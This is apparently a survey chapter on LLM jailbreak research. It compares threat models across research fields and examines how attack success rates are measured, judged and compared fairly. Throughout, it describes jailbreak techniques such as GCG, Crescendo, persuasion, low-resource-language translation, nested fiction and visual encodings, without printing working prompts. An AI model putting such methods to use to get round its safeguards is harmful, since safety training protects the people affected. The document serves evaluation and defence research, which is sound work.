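Even for classifiers, researchers doubted that small changes to an input posed a real danger. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes such changes as part of a "standard" threat model with unclear relevance to real deployments. Carlini said, "This is not a real threat", but he thought the changes revealed something fundamental about how easily machine learning models fail.

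Researchers who jailbreak models with pictures now assume two different attackers. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides the attacks into those that people design by hand and those that a program optimizes. A hand-designed picture disguises the harmful request in its visible content, and the attacker needs only to upload it. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four such attacks on six models. One put the request into a visual code and succeeded 40.9% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code in text. This suggests that safety training on text carried over poorly to pictures. A limit on pixel changes would make no sense for these attacks, or for the plain images that Liu and colleagues used in *MM-SafetyBench*, because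 they depend on what the picture shows.

To optimize a picture, the attacker usually needs the weights of some model, but may then use the picture on a different model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks* aims for a single picture that works for many requests and on many models. CVPR 2026 also included a paper on transferable visual jailbreaks, cited in *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026). A pixel limit still has some use for these attacks, because it lets researchers compare search methods and because an attack that succeeds within the limit would also succeed without it.

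### NLP and machine learning: language and optimization

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change, since a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a limit on how unusual a text may be. An N-gram model estimates from counts in a large body of text how likely each word is, given the few words before it. (In practice it uses tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The perplexity of a text with $T$ words is

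$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_{t-N+1},\dots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

A text has a perplexity of 50 if every word has a probability of 1 in 50, while a string of gibberish in which every word has a probability of 1 in 50,000 has a perplexity of 50,000. A limit of 1,000 would let the attacker use the first text but not the second. Researchers can use the same word-sequence counts for attacks on any model, and can look up which sequences make a text unusual.

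This limit keeps the attacker's text fluent, much as a gibberish filter would, but unlike the limit on pixels, it does not keep the meaning fixed. Persuasive requests in ordinary prose pass easily, so the limit is more useful for comparing optimized strings than for describing everything a real user might try.

Other researchers treat jailbreaking as a language problem and assume an attacker who writes well or has a model that does. In Zeng and colleagues' ACL paper, the attacker persuades the model. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), the attacker sends an invented conversation, using one language model to write it and another to rate the responses. Each query can contain several turns with role labels. Developers using a model's API can generally send such a query, but people in a chat window can usually write only their own side of the conversation.

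*TASO* treats the jailbreak as an optimization problem. Its attacker has the weights and gradients of open models but only black-box access to commercial ones, which here includes the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. OpenAI's interface provided these for up to 20 tokens. The black-box attacker in *Diagnose Before You Refine* sees only the responses. An attacker who also sees probabilities can tell when a failed attempt came close, even if the refusal looks the same as any other.

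Security researchers have been just as inconsistent. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose "gray-box" attacker matched the "white-box" attacker in another. A third paper denied the attacker access to the model and, in the same sentence, granted access through its interface. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend avoiding the "box" terms and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component of the system.

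Some attackers fit neither term. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) assumes an attacker who can read and alter the output of every internal layer while the model runs but cannot compute gradients. The paper aims to measure how harmful a bare model's responses can become in the worst case, and it does not cover commercial chatbots. Under a strict definition, this is not a jailbreak, because the attacker changes the model's computation instead of its input.

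### Seven recent threat models

The table compares seven works from November 2025 to October 2026 that state which attackers they assume. Two of them set common rules for comparing methods. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests combinations of attacks and defenses, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests chatbots and similar services.

| Work | Access | Limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|
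| Xu and colleagues | either responses only or full access to the model; no fine-tuning or prefilling | low effort, but no number |
| *TASO* | weights and gradients of open models; responses and some probabilities from commercial ones | none in the threat model |
| *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* | reads and changes internal outputs; no gradients | none in the threat model, which limits data instead |
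| *Diagnose Before You Refine* | responses only | a fixed number of queries |
| *ContextualJailbreak* | responses only; can send several turns in one query | a fixed number per harmful request |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | user's prompt only, in a single turn | equal for all methods in a subcategory |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | one prompt and its response | one |

The attackers in the last two rows are the weakest. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* restricts every method to the same narrow access because existing implementations make inconsistent assumptions about the attacker. It limits queries because they cost money and because a provider may notice repeated suspicious requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* makes no assumptions about the system that receives the prompt, so it can test a bare model or a service with several filters. It compares the same hazardous request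 with and without a jailbreak to separate the jailbreak's effect from the model's tendency to answer anyway. But it excludes attackers who adapt over several turns, so a good score provides no evidence about attacks like Crescendo.

Seven works are too few to show how common each assumption is, and the table does not sort them by conference, so it cannot be used to compare the families. Among the older papers with a settled venue, Crescendo (USENIX Security), *MM-SafetyBench* (ECCV), *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs* (ACL) and *Tree of Attacks* (NeurIPS) cover all four families, and in each the attacker can succeed just by sending inputs. This suggests, only tentatively, that access may depend more on the type of attack than on the conference. The clearest difference is in the formal rules. USENIX Security and CCS ask for a statement of the attacker, while none of the four criteria that NeurIPS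 reviewers score is specifically about the attacker.

### One result at four conferences

In a hypothetical test, a team downloads an open model and uses its gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model answer harmful requests. With the string added, the open model answers 85 of 100 requests. The team then sends the same 100 prompts to a commercial chatbot, which answers 20.

When a paper tests a jailbreak string on both an open model and a company's chatbot, security reviewers would probably care most about the chatbot result. Anyone who has the open model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, so they hardly need the string. The chatbot's weights are secret, so the string lets attackers do something they couldn't do before. The reviewers would want to know whether the company's filters were on, whether the string works on other companies' models, and what resources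 the search for it required. They might also ask whether the company could block the string with a simple rule.

At a machine learning conference, the figure of 85 could be the main result. Reviewers might ask whether the search finds strings more reliably than older searches given the same computing time, which part of the search accounts for any improvement, and how much the result varies between runs. A paper that answered these questions well could be valuable even if no criminal would use the method.

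NLP reviewers might ask what the string shows about language. If it is gibberish, they might ask whether fluent text can have the same effect, or whether the attack works in other languages. They might also object to a general claim about language models based on one open model and one chatbot.

Vision reviewers would be more likely to see a version of the attack that uses an image. They could ask how much the attack changed the image and whether the team compared its method with others under the same limit on that change. If the attacker is the user, the team could reply that the limit is only for comparing methods, not for hiding the attack.

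The same results could satisfy reviewers in one field and disappoint those in another. It would help for a paper to make two claims with separate threat models, one for an attacker who uses the model's weights to search for jailbreaks and one for an attacker who targets a chatbot without access to its weights.

### Are the attackers realistic?

In a paper at the first SaTML conference, Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defenses that the four main security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data and only 20% experimented on real systems. More than a quarter did not mention costs, and only three gave a figure in dollars, according to the conference slides. The security conferences had evidently accepted many papers whose assumed attackers bore little resemblance to real ones.

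To find out what real attackers do, the team obtained data from a company that detects phishing, in which criminals imitate the website of a bank or another business. In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that looked like possible attempts to fool the detector. The criminals had blurred or cropped logos, or altered the imitated company's name, none of which requires gradients. But a researcher cannot tell from a picture how somebody made it, and the slides' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

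The team also studied a competition in which entrants modified phishing pages to evade detectors. The winners were two people who used 320 queries and finished after 42 days. The third-placed entrant, who worked alone, used 608 queries but finished after 12 days. The 42 days overstate how much the winners worked, because they deliberately waited to see what others did. Still, query counts leave out human time and skill, including in jailbreak papers that advertise how few queries they need.

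Grosse and colleagues, whose paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2024, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack with altered inputs, compared with 34.6% for a black-box attack. Respondents typically allowed outsiders no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven black-box attacks in the comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues found that every attack they covered was possible somewhere, but that researchers often assumed the attacker had too much access.

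These percentages do not carry over to jailbreaks, which the survey did not cover. The team also did not give the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with systems such as ChatGPT. Anyone can query a public chatbot, and anyone with suitable hardware can have white-box access to an open model. Jailbreak researchers also need to explain why someone with the weights would search for a special prompt instead of retraining the model. The best answer is that the prompt might work on another model, which makes transfer central to the threat model.

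### Are the problems too vague?

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, argue instead that researchers made slow progress even on the small, well-defined problem of altered pictures, and that jailbreaks are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Harmful content has no formal definition, and the attacker may write anything. Without some restriction, even asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence would count as an attack, though it reveals no new weakness. They first made this argument at a security workshop, in the 2025 version of their paper, and then at ICML in 2026 under a more pessimistic title.

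Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that researchers have given up toy problems because they are finally dealing with real ones. Researchers could still study an artificial task, for example by limiting the attacker to a fixed-length prefix. Rando and colleagues suggest that authors say whether they want to expose a real danger or advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge the paper accordingly. Demonstrating a real danger can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly, but scientific work needs a narrow problem on which researchers can measure progress.

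On this view, Apruzzese and colleagues are right to demand realism of the first type of paper and right not to demand it of the second. They accept that researchers may study an attacker with perfect knowledge, and object mainly when a company is expected to base its priorities on such an attacker. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because many authors want credit for both, reporting a narrow experiment in the results and describing a real danger in the introduction.

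### What a worst-case attacker can establish

Researchers who give the attacker generous access often reply that it provides a safe upper limit. Let $s(a)$ be the success rate of an attack $a$. Someone with the weights can do everything that someone with only query access can do, so the best attack with the weights must be at least as good:

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{query}}} s(a) \le \max_{a \in A_{\text{weights}}} s(a).$$

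If no attacker with the weights can succeed more than 10% of the time, no attacker without them can either. This is a good reason to test defenses against strong attackers. Such tests also account for the chance that secret details will leak.

Researchers measure only the attacks they tried, and the best possible attack may be much better. For images, gradient descent was a strong way to search for the best attack. For text, Rando and colleagues point out that automatic search is inefficient and that people often find better attacks by hand. A defense might limit a gradient attack with full access to the model to a 5% success rate and still fail against a patient person in a chat window. The 5% would then not be an upper limit on any attacker's success rate, which is one reason reviewers ask for adaptive attacks.

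Attackers without gradients may also differ less from attackers with them than it seems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to Apruzzese and colleagues by assuming, rather than observing, that an attacker without gradients would search much as GCG does, but with random changes instead of gradient-guided ones. If this is right, gradient attacks mainly help researchers find weaknesses faster than others could find them by chance.

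The security researcher Daniel Gruss raises a more basic objection in his talk *Every Threat Model is Wrong*. An adversary can step outside even a pessimistic threat model and attack the system in another way. A defense that withstands the assumed attacker is sure to withstand the real one only if the assumed attacker can do everything the real one can. The white-box attacker of Xu and colleagues, for example, has the language model's weights and gradients but is not allowed to prefill its answer. A defense could withstand every prompt this attacker might write and still fail on a service that lets users supply the opening words of the response.

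## How attack success is measured

Most attack papers report an attack success rate, and most defense papers report how far they lowered one. Suppose a team tests an attack on $n$ harmful requests and allows up to $K$ attempts at each. Let $q_i$ be a request, $y_{i,t}$ the model's response to attempt $t$, and $J$ a judge that gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the usual definition, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a request counts as a success if any of its attempts succeeds:

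$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t \le K} J(q_i, y_{i,t}).$$

If a request counts as a success when any of ten attempts works, an attack that works once on each of 20 out of 50 requests has an ASR of 40%, although only 20 of the 500 responses (4%) were successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "attack success rate" misleading because it sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, but it is the share of goals the attacker reaches.

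The result depends on at least four choices:

- **the request set:** which requests the team tests, and whether a model ought to refuse them;
- **the judge:** what counts as a success;
- **the attempt budget:** how many responses the attack can collect for each request;
- **the sampling settings:** how the model picks its words, and above all its temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

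Papers often omit some of these details. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many definitions of attack success rate (ASR) were ambiguous and that the published code often didn't include the calculation.

### What extra attempts do

If every attempt at a request has the same probability $p$ of success, independently of the others, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

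$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. The increase comes entirely from the number of attempts, since the attack itself doesn't change.

The formula applies to a single request, and requests differ in difficulty. For example, an attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt on every request has an expected ASR of over 99% with 50 attempts. A second attack, with a 20% chance on half of the requests and no chance on the rest, also has an expected ASR of 10% with one attempt, but its ASR can never exceed 50%. A reader therefore cannot calculate the 50-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate alone. Many attacks also use earlier responses to improve the next attempt, so their attempts are not independent.

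Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 sampling settings. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which can be enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed.

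Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well an attacker can do without any jailbreak. In the benchmark by Chu and colleagues, each attack had about 50 attempts, and the best reached 88% success on Llama 2. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests unchanged, 50 times each, at a high temperature, and reached 83%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But most of the other attacks in the benchmark scored below 60% on Llama 2, and it is doubtful that they worked better than repeating the unchanged request.

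### Four kinds of judge

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu et al., 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers released between May 2023 and April 2024 and found four kinds of methods for judging whether an attack succeeded.

A keyword judge searches the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and reports a success if it finds none. This costs almost nothing, but each paper can use its own list of phrases. The GCG paper's list omits "not legal" and "not ethical". A trained classifier gives the response a label or a score. Researchers can also use a language model as the judge, with a prompt that describes what counts as a success. People can also read the responses, which is usually the most accurate and most expensive method. One team in the review paid its readers $27.50 an hour.

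Commercial chat models have been the most common judges since 2024. Keyword matching came second in the review, with 23.1% of uses, and human judges came third. According to Ran and colleagues, one reason researchers keep using keywords is that some well-known attack papers used them and later teams want comparable results. Reusing the method also repeats the early papers' errors.

Ran and colleagues tested 21 judges and one voting combination on 50 responses to GCG attacks on a single model. Human labelers marked 31 responses as successes. The judges' accuracy ranged from 38% to 90%. A judge that labeled every response a success would have been right 62% of the time, and six of the nine keyword judges did worse than that. The best judge was Llama Guard, a classifier built on a language model, but its successor, Llama Guard 2, was right only 70% of the time. Because the test used only 50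 responses to one attack, the ranking of the better judges is uncertain.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) includes a similar check on 100 responses, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct label. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 92% of responses and a keyword judge on 62%. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes, but GPT-4 counted 4.8% of the failures as successes, while the keyword judge counted 53.2%. At that error rate, an attack that never worked would score about 53% with the keyword judge after a single attempt.

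### The StrongREJECT score

A model can avoid refusing without being of any use to the attacker. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), whose authors had failed to replicate a published attack, offers a score that takes this into account. A language model reads the original request and the response, and answers three questions:

1. Does the response refuse? The answer $r$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
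2. How convincing is it, from 1 to 5? This is $c$.
3. How specific is it, from 1 to 5? This is $s$.

The instructions also tell the judge to treat a response as a refusal if nothing in it is relevant to the request. To get the score, researchers convert the two ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, take their average, and set the result to zero if the model refused:

$$z = (1-r)\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s-1}{4}+\frac{c-1}{4}\right) = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

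A response that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness has converted ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, so its score is 0.625. A response that gets 3 for both scores 0.5. A team that counts scores above 0.5 as successes would accept the first response and reject the second, although they differ by one point on one question. A team can avoid the cutoff by reporting the average score, but that average is not an ASR.

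The score measures how helpful a response looks, so a specific, convincing answer can score well even if it is wrong. The judge may also see only part of the model's output. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), for example, gave the judge the final response but not the reasoning the model wrote before it.

### Eight attacks, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can affect the measured ASR. They ran eight attacks on three open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, the request set that came with GCG. They scored the answers with three judges: a keyword list, a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and the language model Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions and a cutoff of 0.5. The table gives the average ASR over the three models.

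| Attack | Keywords | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| *Twenty Queries* attack | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
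| harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| no attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Low-resource languages, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, have little text available for training. The attack that used them ranked first under the keyword judge and the classifier, but last under the StrongREJECT-style judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses gave no help, but the keyword judge wrongly counted them as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

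The other disagreements are harder to interpret. The classifier counted no successes for nested fiction, while the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 56 in 150 cases. Without human labels for each response, it is unclear which was more accurate. Keyword matching can also miss successes. For the persuasion attack on Vicuna, the success rate was 92% with the keyword judge and 100% with the StrongREJECT-style judge, presumably because some helpful responses also contained a phrase from the keyword list.

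In a second experiment on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues changed the attempt budgets and used the StrongREJECT-style judge throughout. Nested fiction first got one response per request and scored 32%, while rewriting ran five searches from different starting points, with up to 25 responses, and scored 64%. When both attacks got five responses and rewriting was cut to a single search, the ranking reversed, with nested fiction rising to 66% and rewriting falling to 16%. Because rewriting lost four of its starting points as well as most of its responses, the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the number of responses alone.

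The third experiment used no jailbreak. Llama 2 had refused all 50 unchanged requests when asked once, according to all three judges. Nguyen and colleagues then asked for 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. The ASR was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT-style judge. From an informal reading, one of the researchers estimated it at about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. If the lower figures are roughly right, though, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing when asked repeatedly.

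These results come from three small open models and may not carry over to commercial ones. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the attacks to the models and computing power they had and did not try to reproduce the original papers' scores, so a low figure in the table does not refute a published one. They ran no significance tests and did not repeat the full experiment. For comparison, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* calculates that an ASR of 50% on 150 requests has a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Chance could easily explain the difference between 37.3% for nested fiction and 36.7% for genetic search, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between 96.0% and 2.7%.

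The StrongREJECT-style judge is a weak point. Nobody has systematically checked it against human labels, and the original StrongREJECT judge's accuracy may not carry over to a different model given the same instructions. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first when Qwen3-30B was the judge.

### How accurate are language models as judges?

The best direct comparison is *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. Five of the judges need a general language model, and Mu used the same one for all five. On the first set, which has 400 responses, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time, and the best judge, JADES, agreed 92.3% of the time. JADES splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately.

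The second set contained 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people had counted only 73 as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench was right on 85.5% of these responses, but a judge that rejected everything would have been right on 78%. Only 64.7% of the responses it called successes had been counted as successes by people. JADES was the best on this set too. Its developers had released only the first set, so familiarity with the data probably doesn't explain its lead on the second.

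In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) used 6,642 human labels and found that judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Much of the difference from Mu's more favorable result probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. They had people label only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, and people considered just 1,437 of these harmful. They then tested other judges on an evenly balanced selection. This left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right.

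Such a test is too pessimistic for an attack that makes one attempt, but it is closer to what happens when an attack makes thousands and keeps the best, because the judge then has thousands of chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts each failed response with independent probability $f$, it will accept at least one of $K$ failures with probability $1-(1-f)^K$. With $f = 0.01$ and $K = 50$ attempts, an attack that never works could have an ASR of 39.5%. Schwinn and colleagues found that Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered versions of a request, benefited particularly from such mistakes.

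Judges can also be too strict. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its three-part judge with human labels on 600 responses, and the two agreed on 89.0%. The judge counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones, so a defender relying on it would overestimate the model's safety.

Overall agreement can hide such problems. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports that Llama Guard agreed with people on 77% of responses from DeepSeek-7B. But its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.145, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the same model, two other judges gave ASRs that differed by about 30%.

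### Noise in repeated runs

A language model acting as a judge may give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested this on five open models with Best-of-N, Crescendo and the attacks from *Twenty Queries* and *Tree of Attacks*, using two versions of Llama Guard as judges. When they counted a success only if all ten of ten verdicts were harmful, instead of accepting a single harmful verdict, the attack success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. For the *Twenty Queries* attack, it fell from 96% to 80%.

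The judge's temperature caused this drop. At a judge temperature of 0, the ASR was the same for one verdict as for ten. At 1.0, the verdicts varied so much that Crescendo's ASR with ten verdicts was 32%, compared with 86% at 0. The ranking of the attacks did not change with the number of verdicts. This is reassuring after the reversals Nguyen and colleagues found, but the attacks compared here all had the same judge and budgets.

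Monteuuis and colleagues regard the success rate as inflated when it relies on one verdict per response. Their stricter rule, which requires ten harmful verdicts out of ten, can instead undercount successes. A judge that recognises a truly harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Requiring a majority of the ten verdicts would be fairer. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes the rate easier to reproduce, but the judge may make the same mistake each time. The evaluation set also had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a rate by 10 percentage points.

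Setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove randomness from a model's answers. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. Haiku's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet's matched only 58.5% of the time.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer et al.) traces further noise to details that papers rarely mention. It reports several runs of GCG against Llama-3.1-8B that varied the chat template, the numerical precision and the filter for unusual characters. Any of these setups could have been an honest attempt at the same experiment. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. If a new attack beats a published GCG result by ten points, the difference may therefore come from the setup.

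Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the difference between the judges varied by attack and by model, reaching 25% for some attacks. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defense check about 100 responses by hand, which takes little time compared with running the experiments.

They also present the case against stricter standards. Large request sets require a lot of compute, because GCG with its usual settings needs 256,000 passes through the model for each request. A small set is enough to detect a large effect. Research on image generation also advanced quickly even though its measures were flawed. These are fair arguments for using rough measurement to find promising ideas, but they are less persuasive when a paper's main claim is that its method leads by a few points.

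### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately, which is measurement validity. In their medical analogy, 65% of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40% survive three years on an old one. Both figures may be accurate, but they don't show that the new drug is better.

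Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published comparison between GCG and an attack that only changes the sampling settings. On a version of Llama 2, the sampling attack scored 89% and GCG 31%. But the sampling attack collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and counted as successful if the best one succeeded, while GCG was judged on one final response. Even a weak attack can score highly with that many responses, so the figures cannot show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, using the strings it produces during its search.

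Even with equal budgets, an attack success rate can fail to measure what a paper claims. Chu and colleagues took the categories for their requests from the usage policies of large AI companies. One request in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model has no obvious reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly allowed requests. High success rates on the political requests therefore don't show that the models broke the policy.

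The judge can also distort a comparison if it makes different errors on different models. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate for one attempt, $\mathrm{TPR}$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $\mathrm{FPR}$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look much less safe than the other. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 50% on both models. On model A, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures, so the expected measured ASR is 46%. On model B, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures, so the expected measured ASR is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. Andriushchenko and colleagues encountered this problem with Claude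 2.1. Their judges often mistook its safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely did so with other models.

Researchers who know the two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

With the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, a measured ASR of 30% would mean a true rate of about 37%. The correction works only if the error rates apply to the model and attack being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask for judge errors broken down by model and attack, which jailbreak papers rarely report.

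### Does practice differ by field?

No count of judges by venue seems to exist. The review by Ran and colleagues sorts its papers by judge but not by venue. Its reference list cites most of them as preprints and names a conference, workshop or journal for only about eleven. One of these appeared at a main security conference, NDSS, and none at a vision conference. That is too few papers to compare how security, vision, NLP and machine learning conferences differ in the judges they use.

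Practice varied within a single conference. Of the four ICLR 2024 papers listed, one judged attack success with keywords and a commercial chat model, one with a trained classifier, one with human reviewers and a commercial chat model, and one with human reviewers and two kinds of classifier.

The review also covers some of the well-known papers whose venues appear in the earlier table. The preprints of *Twenty Queries* (SaTML), *Tree of Attacks* (NeurIPS), *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs* (ACL) and *Simple Adaptive Attacks* (ICLR) all used commercial chat models as judges. According to the review, the two security papers used other judges: *Do Anything Now* used people and an open chat model, and Crescendo used a commercial classifier. These papers are too few and too famous to represent their fields, and the published versions may use different judges.

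Criticism of attack success rate (ASR) comes from several fields. Chouldechova and colleagues published theirs at NeurIPS, and in NLP, ACL Rolling Review has warned about unproven judges. At the IEEE symposium, Xu and colleagues objected that most benchmarks measure only an attack's ASR, not whether it works consistently or on other models. They proposed seven measures for attacks, three for defenses and four for judges. Finding out whether the fields differ would require checking where the 90 papers in the review were finally published and which judges the published versions used.

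## Which comparisons reviewers expect

Whether an attack success rate of 60% is impressive depends on what other methods achieve under the same conditions, so reviewers expect comparisons. Researchers proposing a new attack should compare it with earlier attacks, giving each the same number of attempts. Those proposing a defense have to test it against attackers who know how it works and can keep trying for as long as they like.

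An experiment that tests a defense well may be useless for comparing attacks. Suppose a new attack gets past a defense on 70% of requests with 1,000 attempts at each, while an older attack gets past it on 20% with ten attempts at each. This shows that the defense fails against a persistent attacker, but not that the new attack is better than the old one.

### A fair baseline

A fair comparison tests the new attack and the baseline on the same requests and target models, with the same judge and attempt budget. The models also need the same system prompt and the same limit on response length. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the length limit alone could change a keyword-based ASR by up to 30%, presumably because a longer response is more likely to contain a phrase that the judge counts as a refusal.

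Companies often update commercial models without announcing it, which Rando and colleagues think makes meaningful comparisons nearly impossible. At a minimum, a team has to run its new attack and the baseline in the same period, rather than copy the baseline's figure from an older paper. Even then, the new attack may do better only because it is less well known. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, tested a popular hand-written prompt that succeeded on 90% of requests to the open model Vicuna but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They suspect that OpenAI had blocked the prompt because it was so well known.

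Attempt budgets are easy to miscount. In the same tests, a random-search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2 with an average of 25 queries, while GCG succeeded on 3% with 256,000. But the average of 25 excludes the queries the attackers had already used to improve their prompt template and find a good starting point. An attacker can reuse this preparation on many requests, so the average is a valid but partial count of the queries needed.

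The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new attack. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of its own attack on 100 requests and reports the best one, but runs the baseline once with default settings. Suppose also that every version, old or new, has a true success rate of 50%. Each measured rate then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or five percentage points. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59%, and the team will report a nine-point improvement that doesn't exist. The false advantage disappears if the team chooses its best variant on one set of requests and measures it on another.

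### Two benchmarks from 2024

Before HarmBench, researchers rarely met these conditions. Mazeika and colleagues listed ten papers on automated or human-written attacks and found nine different evaluation setups. GCG was the closest to a common baseline, appearing in six of the ten. Three papers covered only one method each. Readers could not tell from the published figures which attack was strongest.

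HarmBench standardizes many of the test conditions. It has 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 requests for tuning and 410 for the final test, and they forbid tuning an attack or defense on the test requests. They also set response length at 512 tokens. Some earlier teams had measured success with the same judge that guided their attack, so an attack could score well by fooling that judge. HarmBench therefore uses a separate classifier. Mazeika and colleagues also checked how classifiers handled difficult cases, such as a model that first refuses and then complies.

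HarmBench tested 18 attacks against 33 models and defenses. No attack worked well on every model, no defense stopped every attack, and larger models were not more robust than smaller ones. If a team tests its attack on only one or two models, its choice of models could therefore make the attack look more effective than it is.

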